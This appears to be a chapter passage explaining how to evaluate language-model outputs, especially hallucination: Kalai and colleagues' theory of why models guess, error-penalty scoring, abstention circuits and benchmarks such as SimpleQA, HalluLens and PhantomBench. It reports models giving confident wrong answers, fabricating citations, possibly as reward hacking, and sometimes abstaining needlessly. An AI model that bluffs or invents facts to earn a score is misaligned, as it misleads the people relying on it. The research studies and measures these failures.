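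Safety is clearer as a separate condition that an output must meet before anyone assesses its desirability. Stretching relevance to exclude unsafe outputs would make the term meaningless, because accuracy, format and relevance all concern how well an output serves the person who requested it, while much of safety concerns other people.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

A model that replies "I don't know" makes no false statement, but it doesn't do the task. A confident wrong answer is inaccurate, but it can have the right format and address the question. An evaluator who only counted how many of the three criteria each response met would score the abstention no higher than that wrong answer.

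*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI ranks a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. This order suits most factual questions, because a person who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

Kalai and colleagues call the ranking vague because it does not show how much worse a wrong answer is, which they argue depends on the situation. Making up what an acronym stands for does less harm than making up an elevator's capacity limit. The direction of an error can matter too, since overstating the limit on an elevator sign is dangerous, while understating it is a nuisance. In some situations the order itself may be wrong. Someone trying to remember a film's title would probably prefer three bad guesses to "I don't know".

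The ranking also omits answers that begin "I would guess", which give the user both some information and a warning. Kalai and colleagues admit that their division into correct, incorrect and abstaining is deliberately simple. They suggest stating in the question how serious an error would be, so that the model can take this into account, but acknowledge that users rarely do anything like this. A definition of desirability for a particular task should therefore include how serious errors are, because the prompt probably won't.

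### When the user wants invention

Accuracy can even be the wrong goal. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user writing a satirical article about the economy asks for made-up official statistics, and OpenAI wants the model to provide them. Real statistics would be more accurate but would not be what the user asked for.

OpenAI's rule is that explicit instructions, but not implicit ones, can override the model's default honesty towards the user. This is also a good rule for judging desirability. An invented number is acceptable only if the user has explicitly asked for one. Even then, a request for fake unemployment figures does not allow the model to invent a quotation from a real minister.

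Tang and colleagues tested the common assumption that a model with more imagination must also hallucinate more, by scoring each response for both imagination and hallucination. They gave 80 prompts to 79 models from 18 providers, with reasoning modes switched off. Each prompt specified what the model could invent and what it had to leave unchanged.

Two of the story prompts show the difference between imagination and hallucination. In one, visitors have to find their way out of a building despite a broken compass and flickering lights. According to the fact sheet, a character named Priya remembers left and right by touch, and the marble floor has raised cracks. One model had Priya feel the cracks and use them as a map to the exit. This idea was new but used only facts from the sheet, and it received a top score for imagination. In the other story, Otto has to return a lost pouch of coins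 in thick fog and can identify coins by their weight. A model had him recognise from the weight that the coins came from Sima's spice stall, where Sima happened to know the owner. The sheet supports neither step, so Tang and colleagues counted both as hallucinations.

Writing down what a model may invent does not settle every case, and some of their decisions are debatable. Another prompt was to describe what would follow if footsteps left a faint glow for one minute, with no other magic. One model's answer included security systems that detect the glow, which Tang and colleagues marked as a severe violation of the premise. But if people can see the glow, an ordinary camera could presumably record it.

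The scoring relied on automatic checks, such as how rare an idea was or whether a citation matched its source, without a judge model. Tang and colleagues combined these into seven types of imagination and nine types of hallucination, and calculated each score in three ways:

- raw score = the combined result of the checks
- gated score = raw score × g, where g runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the response kept to the prompt's limits
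- residual score = gated score − β × the average hallucination score on the same kind of task, where β is a fixed weight

They adjusted the hallucination scores correspondingly. This gave 7 × 9 × 3 = 189 correlations across the models, each between −1 and 1. A positive correlation would mean that models with more of one type of imagination also had more of one type of hallucination. Only 23 correlations remained significant after corrections for the number of tests, overlap between the checks and the models' general capability. Of these, 22 were negative and one was weakly positive (+0.27). For example, models that wrote better stories within the limits added fewer unsupported details (−0.66 with the gated scores).

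The pattern also appeared within individual prompts. On all 55 prompts where the scores varied enough to test, the more imaginative models hallucinated less, and the result was significant for 54 of those prompts. Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination.

That goes further than the evidence. The residual score subtracts hallucination from imagination, which can itself produce a negative correlation, and the strongest result in the study (−0.81) uses this score. The six significant correlations between raw scores don't have this problem and are still negative, from −0.51 to −0.60, but they are the least stable. When Tang and colleagues left out one provider's models at a time, as few as 17% of the raw results survived, compared with at least 70% of the gated ones.

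Human ratings show a much weaker link between imagination and unsupported content. Two annotators rated 6,640 responses on both, and their ratings matched the automatic scores fairly well on each scale. Across the models, though, the correlation between the two human scales was −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11), compared with −0.41 for the automatic scores. That interval includes zero, so the human ratings are compatible with no link.

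Still, neither the automatic scores nor the human ratings suggest that more imaginative models generally hallucinate more. A user who wants a lively story that respects a list of facts has no reason to accept errors in those facts for the sake of creativity. For such tasks, accuracy should mean that the output gets the given facts right and includes invented details only where the user allows them.

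### A specification for one task

Accuracy, format and relevance become usable criteria once someone has written down what each means for a particular task. The example below is for a law firm that wants short summaries of court judgments.

| Point to settle | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task and reader | Summarise the attached judgment for a lawyer who has to decide whether to read it in full. |
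| Reference | The attached text of the judgment and nothing else. |
| Accuracy | The judgment supports every statement. Names, dates and sums match it exactly. True additions from elsewhere count as errors. |
| Format | At most 150 words of plain prose, with a paragraph number from the judgment after each sentence. The firm's lawyers set this format. |
| Relevance | The summary covers the parties, the legal question, the outcome and the court's main reason. |
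| Uncertainty | If the judgment is unclear on one of these points, the model points this out and does not guess. |
| Cost of errors | A wrong outcome makes the whole summary unacceptable. A missing reason costs the lawyer a few minutes. |
| Safety | The summary does not identify anyone to whom the court granted anonymity. |
| Invention | None. |

The same firm might want a fictional judgment for training new staff. The model could make up the parties, the dates and the sums, as long as they were consistent. Every statute and precedent would still have to be real, and the word "fictional" should appear on every page in case somebody tries to cite the judgment in court.

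## Why models guess, and how to score guesses and abstentions

Language models guess partly because predicting text teaches them what an answer looks like, such as a birthday, even if they never learned the particular date. They also guess because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. Testers can discourage guessing by deducting points for errors. The larger the deduction, the higher an answer's chance of being right must be for it to be worth giving.

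Kalai and colleagues, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, published this explanation in *Nature* in April 2026. Their longer preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), opens with a test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Generating text is harder than classifying it

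Developers train a model in two stages. Pretraining on next-token prediction produces a base model. Post-training turns it into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. The mathematical part of the argument applies only to base models.

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains no false statements. A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting its training text, but neither would achieve the aim of pretraining, which is to match how often different texts occur.

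Their proof turns the language model into a classifier, a program that sorts texts into valid ones and errors. The classifier takes the probability that the model gives to a text and accepts the text as valid if this exceeds a cut-off. If the classifier makes many mistakes, the model must generate many errors. The exact statement uses these symbols:

- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them, both finite.
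- p(x) is the probability of text x in the source of the training data. Errors have probability zero there.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the model generates x.
- err is the total probability that the model gives to errors, p̂(E).
- err_iiv is the classifier's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors drawn from E with equal chances. The classifier accepts x if p̂(x) > 1/|E|.
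- T is the set of texts above this cut-off, and δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)| is the gap between the model's total probability for them and the source's.

The bound is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can go wrong by accepting an error or rejecting a valid text. Each accepted error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

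Suppose that the classifier rejects valid texts with a total probability of m in the source, which make up m/2 of the test. The model gives all the texts below the cut-off a total probability of at least m − δ. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because at most |V| of them are below the cut-off and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least m − |V|/|E| − δ, is the probability of errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

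The bound is informative only when δ, which measures a weak form of miscalibration, is small. Pretraining tends to keep it small because, if a model gave the texts above the cut-off too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions. Kalai and colleagues compare this weak calibration to expecting a weather forecaster's average forecast to match the share of days on which it rains.

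### Birthdays that appear only once

Birthdays illustrate the bound because they follow no pattern a model could learn. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data and the model always answers with a date, the best it can do is give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, so it is wrong 99.7% of the time (364/365).

For questions, |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. This example has two valid answers, the true date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. Every date's probability is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the classifier rejects all the dates, including the true one. It is therefore wrong on half of the test, δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%.

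To estimate how many questions are of this kind, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr. This is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number N of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations seen only once. If 200 of 1,000 mentions of birthdays concern people who come up only once, roughly a fifth of further mentions will concern people who have not come up at all. Nothing in the model can depend on their dates. In the supplement to the article, Kalai and colleagues even treat these dates as if somebody drew them at random after training had ended.

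Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact bound is weaker because it includes correction terms. Before subtracting δ, these lower the 20% to about 18% with 100 million training examples and to about 8% with a million.

The singleton rate is also a share of mentions rather than people. If 200 people appear once and 800 appear ten times each, there are 8,200 mentions and the rate is only 2.4%. The error rate weights questions in the same way, so a celebrity whose birthday comes up often counts for more.

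Adding "I don't know" to the training data does not remove the problem. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as "I don't know" appears in its training data, and it guesses on the remaining questions about people it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple procedure that does this with an error rate close to the lower bound, so the bound can hardly be improved in this setting.

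The result rests on several simplifying assumptions: the training data contain no errors, each fact has only one wording, and the correct answers are random and independent of one another. Another assumption is that training questions and later questions come from the same distribution, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic. They expect more errors under real conditions.

Some hallucinations need another explanation. National capitals appear so often in training data that their singleton rate is about zero, which makes the bound uninformative, and models rarely get them wrong. References to published work should also have a low singleton rate, because authors, publishers and other researchers all mention them. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem therefore explains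 invented birthdays better than it explains the invented citations that have caused trouble in courts and journals.

It also allows for models that do not hallucinate. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text, so δ is large. Post-training can also change a model's calibration. The preprint reproduces charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In principle, post-training could teach models to abstain whenever they would otherwise guess.

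### Why accuracy rates reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing that remains to the tests developers use to compare models. A typical test measures accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer and an abstention both earn zero. Any answer that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a birthday picked at random scores better on average, because it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

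"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten widely used tests, including the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception is WildBench, where a judge model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with hallucinations, so an abstention may still score lower than an invented answer.

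Kalai and colleagues gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the results show what an accuracy rate can leave out.

| Share of all questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has a higher accuracy rate than GPT-5-mini, but it made more than three times as many errors. Deducting a tenth of a point per error would be enough to reverse their ranking. GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate is 20.8% of all questions but 57% of the questions it answered, compared with 79% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini was more likely than o4-mini to abstain when it should, but fewer than half of the answers it gave were correct.

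### How an error penalty sets the threshold

Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. L is the error penalty. If a model's answer has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × L

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging q − L + qL > 0 gives q(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

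q > t, where t = L/(1 + L)

If a model is 60% sure, its expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 at L = 1 and 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 at L = 3, so it gains by answering at the lower penalty and loses at the higher one. The table gives the expected score for answering at the four penalties Kalai and colleagues used.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
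| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The calculation assumes that a model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model assigns 80% confidence to answers that are right only 60% of the time. At L = 3, that confidence implies an average gain of 0.2 points per answer, so the model will answer, but it will lose 0.6 points per answer on average.

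For a chosen threshold t, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t). The preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but this formula gives 3, as does the published article. Testers can create the same incentive by giving t points for abstaining and none for an error. Kalai and colleagues prefer this version because it is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

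Penalties for wrong answers are much older than language models. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Candidates know the rule in advance, whereas most AI tests with error penalties leave them out of the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the rule in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. A test with a hidden penalty may favour models that abstain often or models that guess often, depending on the penalty its designers chose. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can score best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

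### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested this proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. It describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as it can and skips those where it is not confident. But developers often use accuracy as the headline result.

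The experiment compared each model's ordinary answers with those it gave using a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether the two answers were consistent. It gave the first answer if they were and abstained if they weren't. The prompt contained only the question in one condition and also stated the scoring rule in the other. Repeated answers can also help detect hallucinations in longer texts.

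Each cell below gives the mean score per question, first without the consistency check and then with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
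| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The scores at L = 0 are accuracy rates. With the rule hidden, the consistency check lowered all four, so a developer who cared about accuracy would have had a reason to leave the check out. But it also reduced the share of questions answered wrongly, from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 47% to 15% for Grok 4. These shares are the differences between the first two columns, because with a hidden rule the score at L = 1 is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones.

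At L = 1, the consistency check raised every score whether or not the prompt stated the penalty, so the penalty alone was enough to favour the check. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4.

The improvements in the third column are weaker evidence. Abstaining makes no sense when the prompt tells the model always to make its best guess, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers. The small gains from this change do not show that an accuracy test can reward abstention.

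Stating the rule also separated the two smaller OpenAI models' ability to answer correctly from their tendency to guess. GPT-5-mini, which abstains more often, had come second to o4-mini, but when the prompt told both to make their best guess, it got 21.8% of the questions right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

All four larger models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, they all had negative scores at L = 3 and L = 9 and would have done better by never answering. A negative score means that the share of given answers that were correct was below the threshold set in the prompt, which was 75% at L = 3 and 90% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence. They ran the models in February 2026 with default settings and without adjusting for cost, so the table is not a fair ranking of the four.

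Kalai and colleagues concede that tests with hidden scoring rules are closer to ordinary use, because people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model might learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing when it doesn't, and tests that always state their scoring rules would not reveal this. Evaluators should therefore also test ordinary questions that don't mention penalties, and penalize errors according to how much they would harm the people asking.

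### Risk-coverage curves

An evaluator who doesn't want to commit to one penalty can draw a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is its hallucination rate among those answers. Suppose a model answers ten questions, the evaluator ranks the answers from most to least confident, and the fifth, eighth and ninth are wrong. Accepting only the top four gives 40% coverage and zero risk. Accepting seven gives 70% coverage and 14% risk, and accepting all ten gives 100% coverage and 30% risk. The curve joins these points and the ones between them.

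The point on the curve with the highest total score depends on the error penalty, L. In this example, accepting all ten answers is best at L = 0 (7 points), accepting seven is best at L = 1 (6 − 1 = 5 points), and accepting four is best at L = 3 (4 points). Since the curve shows the best point for any penalty, the evaluator can choose the penalty later.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, used risk-coverage curves to test a way of teaching abstention without labels for which answers are right. They measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's answer, then trained six small models to respond "I'm not sure" to questions where confidence was low. The area under the curve, where lower is better, was 7% to 28% smaller than without selection by confidence.

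This caution reduced coverage, the share of questions the models answered, so the hallucination rate and coverage are informative only together. Llama-3.1-8B's hallucination rate among answered questions fell from 44.5% to 16.4%, but it answered only 38% of the questions. Qwen3-4B's rate fell from 66.0% to 18.5%, but it answered only 9%. Training on labelled right and wrong answers gave similar results at similar coverage.

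The method cannot catch errors that a model makes confidently. Asaria and colleagues report that 36% of all items were wrong answers given too confidently for the signal to flag. That percentage must come from a setting with higher coverage than the figures above. A risk-coverage curve shows this weakness as risk that stays high even when the evaluator accepts only the most confident answers.

Calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence differs from actual accuracy, is a poor substitute. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a calibration error of zero. The curve also has a practical limit, because it needs a confidence score for every answer and a chatbot that simply answers or declines provides only one point on it.

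### Answering and abstaining inside the model

A model may guess even when its internal state contains signs that it should not. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. Some questions were unanswerable, either because no definitive answer exists or because the accompanying text lacks the necessary information.

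Before writing its first token, a model assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary. The team calculated a margin by taking the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer and subtracting the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". A margin of zero or more predicts an answer, and a negative margin predicts an abstention. These predictions matched what the models did in 97.6% of cases.

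The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions, so the models' internal states contained information about which questions they could answer. A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time. Still, the models preferred to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the averages for individual models ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

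To find the components responsible, the researchers used the fact that every component in these models adds to a running total that determines the final scores. A model processes text in a stack of layers, each containing attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a further processing block. The researchers gave each component a scaling factor that could reduce its output, and trained these factors to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to raise all the factors and once with pressure to lower them.

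Most dials followed the pressure. Nguyen and colleagues classed components whose dials stayed up despite it as promoting answers, and those whose dials stayed down despite it as promoting abstention. The two groups together made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and those that promote answers tended to sit in earlier layers. On average, the margin moved towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model eventually abstained. In those cases, it then dropped sharply in the remaining layers. When this late drop was too small, the model answered a question that it should have declined.

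The team checked this by changing the components' strength. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones even a thousandfold did not eliminate unsupported answers. The two kinds of component do not have entirely separate roles. Removing the answer-promoting ones also made models answer more often, apparently because they help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

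A small additional network that read the components directly raised the share of correct decisions to 81.4%, 12.2 points above the models' own, and cut unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Without it, these small models not only guessed when they should have abstained but also declined nearly a third of the questions they could have answered. Making them more cautious across the board would therefore reduce wrong guesses but increase unnecessary abstentions.

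The study does not address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai's birthday is. The circuit may work differently when a model merely failed to learn the answer. Studying finished models also cannot show whether the late correction is weak because post-training rewarded guessing.

### How much of the guessing grading explains

Some researchers consider hallucination unavoidable however models are graded. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, list misaligned tests as only one of four sources of hallucination and put mathematical limits first. One of their proofs numbers all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the true answer to each input as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one input. They also cite the halting problem, which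 is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. No computer program can do this correctly in every case.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. The halting proof allows only "yes" or "no", so it shows that no model can answer every question correctly, not that a model must state falsehoods. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse such a question, but they regard refusal as a sign of incompleteness. That is fair, but an incomplete answer and a false one are very different failures for someone who acts on the output.

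OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, argues that no model can always be right, because some real questions have no answer that a model could determine, however large it is and however well it searches. Scoring still matters as models become more accurate, because accuracy tests would reward guessing on those questions. The post adds that a small model can sometimes recognise its limits more easily than a larger one. For example, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to judge how likely its answer is to be right.

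It is harder to settle whether accuracy tests cause models to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing maximises an accuracy score and show that accuracy scores are common. They argue that developers choose data, designs and finished models with these scores in mind, but they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare the results. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

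Naboulsi (2026) objects in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* that they do not separate a model's lack of knowledge from its incentive to guess. The study tested 12 versions of open models, from different stages of training, on 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. Some questions had a real but little-known citation to find, and others had none. A model that merely lacks knowledge should do about equally badly on both.

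Post-training raised the rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models. Both results fit the incentive explanation, since post-training often rewards answers that look well supported. But the increase wasn't largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. Post-trained models may just be better at following instructions, including requests for citations they can't accurately provide. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, is "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

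*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes closer to such an experiment. It gives a model a reward of one if everything in its output is factually correct and zero otherwise. Hallucinations in open-ended answers fell by 39.3%, and on short questions the models learned to say "I don't know" when they lacked the knowledge. This doesn't contradict Kalai and colleagues' argument that all-or-nothing rewards encourage guessing, because their argument applies to graders that give abstentions zero. A factuality check doesn't penalize "I don't know", which contains no false statement. A more direct test would train two copies of the same model with rewards that differ only in the score for "I don't know".

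## Measuring invented facts with short questions

A short factual question usually has one right answer, such as a name or a date, so an evaluator can mark thousands of responses quickly. A good test combines questions the model could know the answer to with questions nobody can answer. The evaluator should report the number of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because a model can lower most hallucination rates by answering fewer questions.

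### Answerable and unanswerable questions

The evaluator writes answerable questions from a chosen reference, making sure that each has exactly one answer in it. For the unanswerable questions, the evaluator makes up species, companies or events and searches for each name to check that it isn't real. The model gets one question at a time, without documents or a search engine. Tests with several turns of conversation need a different design.

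A person or a judge model then marks each response. A response to an answerable question can be correct, wrong or an abstention. An unanswerable question has no correct answer, so the marker only has to decide whether the model treated the invented thing as real.

Each set of questions detects a failure that the other misses. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything gets a perfect score on invented species but fails the answerable questions. A model that knows a great deal can do well on the answerable questions and still make something up when it is asked about a name it has never seen.

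### Questions drawn from Wikipedia

Bang and colleagues built both sets for *HalluLens*. For the answerable questions, called PreciseWikiQA, they sampled 5,000 good Wikipedia articles, 500 from each of ten levels of difficulty. The level depends on the article's importance within Wikipedia, a rough measure of how often its subject comes up in training data.

A language model reads one section of each article and writes a question, such as "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?" In a separate step, it answers the question from the same section. Bang and colleagues discard questions that cannot be answered from the section or whose answers are longer than ten words. They then ask the tested models the remaining questions, and a judge model compares the responses with the reference answers.

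They generate new questions for every evaluation because fixed tests tend to leak into training data. Once questions and answers are on the internet, developers may collect them even if they try not to. A model can then recite the answers, and its score no longer indicates how well it answers other questions.

The drawback is that two evaluators never use quite the same test. But in three runs with different questions, the scores varied by only about one percentage point on average, and the models' ranking stayed the same. A developer can still raise a model's score by training it on more of Wikipedia, but that would also improve the model's knowledge.

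The table shows four of the 13 models. The shares of wrong answers follow from the other two columns.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.6% | 43.3% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 31.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.7% | 8.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 73.4% | 13.9% |

GPT-4o gave the most correct answers of the 13 models, but also almost four times as many wrong answers as Llama-3.1-405B. If each wrong answer lost a point, Llama-3.1-405B would score 20 points per hundred questions and GPT-4o would score 9. Llama-3.1-8B made the fewest errors, but only because it answered about one question in six, and it got nearly half of those wrong.

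These 2024 models are useful mainly as illustrations. One pair shows how an update can increase both accuracy and guessing. Llama-3.1-70B answered 30.1% of the questions correctly and 17.9% incorrectly, while Llama-3.3-70B answered 39.8% correctly and 40.2% incorrectly.

Bang and colleagues call every abstention on these questions a "false refusal", since the answer is presumably in the training data. That label is harsh when the fact appeared only once in the data and the model did not retain it, so an evaluator might prefer to report abstentions without calling them errors.

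### Species, bookshops and battles that do not exist

NonExistentRefusal, the set of unanswerable questions in *HalluLens*, uses two kinds of invented names. For the first kind, Bang and colleagues mixed words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines to make new names, such as the species "Penapis lusitanica". They then checked the new names against lists of real ones.

For the second kind, language models made up businesses, events and products, such as the Hong Kong bookshop Storyhouse. Models often correctly identify names they generated themselves as fictional, so two models supplied the names and a third combined them, with the three rotating roles. Bang and colleagues then searched the web to make sure none of these inventions existed.

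Llama-3.1-405B treated 11.5% of the mixed names and 2.3% of the made-up businesses, events and products as real. GPT-4o did so for 65.9% and 18.7%, and Mistral-7B for 94.7% and 78.0%. All 13 models did worse on the mixed names, perhaps because an invented Latin name looks much like thousands of obscure real ones.

A low hallucination rate does not always mean that a model can tell invented items from real ones. Google's Gemma models gave no information about any medicine, real or invented, so they avoided errors on the invented ones without detecting them. Yes-or-no marks also do not record warnings that accompany a hallucination. For example, a Claude model described the nonexistent plant "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant native to Mexico, then added that it could say nothing more with confidence.

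Jung and Gonen (2026) extended this kind of test to 62,411 invented terms and names in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They replaced words in real terms, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", and joined common phrases to rarer words to make names such as "Battle for Wagner". They discarded anything that appeared in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A web search suggested that 4.6% of the concepts they rechecked might exist, but excluding these did not change the findings.

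Jung and Gonen also varied the question, asking six small models (7 to 12 billion parameters) whether each thing exists and, separately, what it means. The models failed to abstain on 16.2% of the questions about existence and 33.4% of those about meaning. A question about meaning presupposes that the thing exists, and models often answer as if it does.

The gap is even wider in newer commercial models. On a smaller set of invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash failed on 6.3% of the questions about existence and 41.6% of those about meaning. People who come across an unfamiliar term usually ask what it means, so a test with only existence questions would make models look much safer than they are.

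Hallucination rates also differed widely between models. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3% of all the questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. The most cautious models also tended to abstain more often on questions about common, real concepts, so part of their advantage comes from abstaining more in general.

Specialised training had mixed effects. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, hallucinated on 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for a general model of the same size. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, did so on 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for its general counterpart. Lawyers may therefore get more hallucinations if they choose a legal model over a general one.

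Because hardly anyone asks about invented concepts like "entermolecule chemistry", Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that occur at most 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare ones (0.78) and much less with abstention on common ones (0.31). Invented names are therefore a reasonable substitute for obscure subjects, where checking answers is slow and expensive.

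The marking is still imperfect, because a response that counts as an abstention can also contain invented details. Jung and Gonen read 64 such responses and found false or invented details in 11. When they asked about a nonexistent "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known accident, then described a collision involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport in November 2017.

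Some invented terms also have a fairly obvious meaning. A doctor might reasonably explain "levamisole dermatitis", one of the examples, as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole, even if nobody had used the phrase before. Jung and Gonen treat a guess based on the parts of a term as abstention, but a model that gives the same explanation without calling it a guess may count as hallucinating.

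### AA-Omniscience and its current scores

The company Artificial Analysis publishes scores for current models on its test AA-Omniscience and adds new models as they come out. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, so answers are checked against established facts rather than the training data. The designers used the results of leading models to keep the questions difficult.

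The models have no search engine, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge model grades each response as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. One question is about the energy content of coal coke, which is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28 is wrong.

If c is the number of correct answers, w the number of wrong answers and n the number of questions, the two main measures are:

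index = 100 × (c − w)/n

hallucination rate = w/(n − c)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and in effect subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Subtracting the index from the accuracy rate gives wrong answers as a share of all questions.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page for April 2026 lists GPT-5.5 with 57% correct and an index of 20. The model therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of the questions (57 − 20). These make up 86% of the 43% that it didn't answer correctly, and *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, from The Decoder, reports this share as the hallucination rate.

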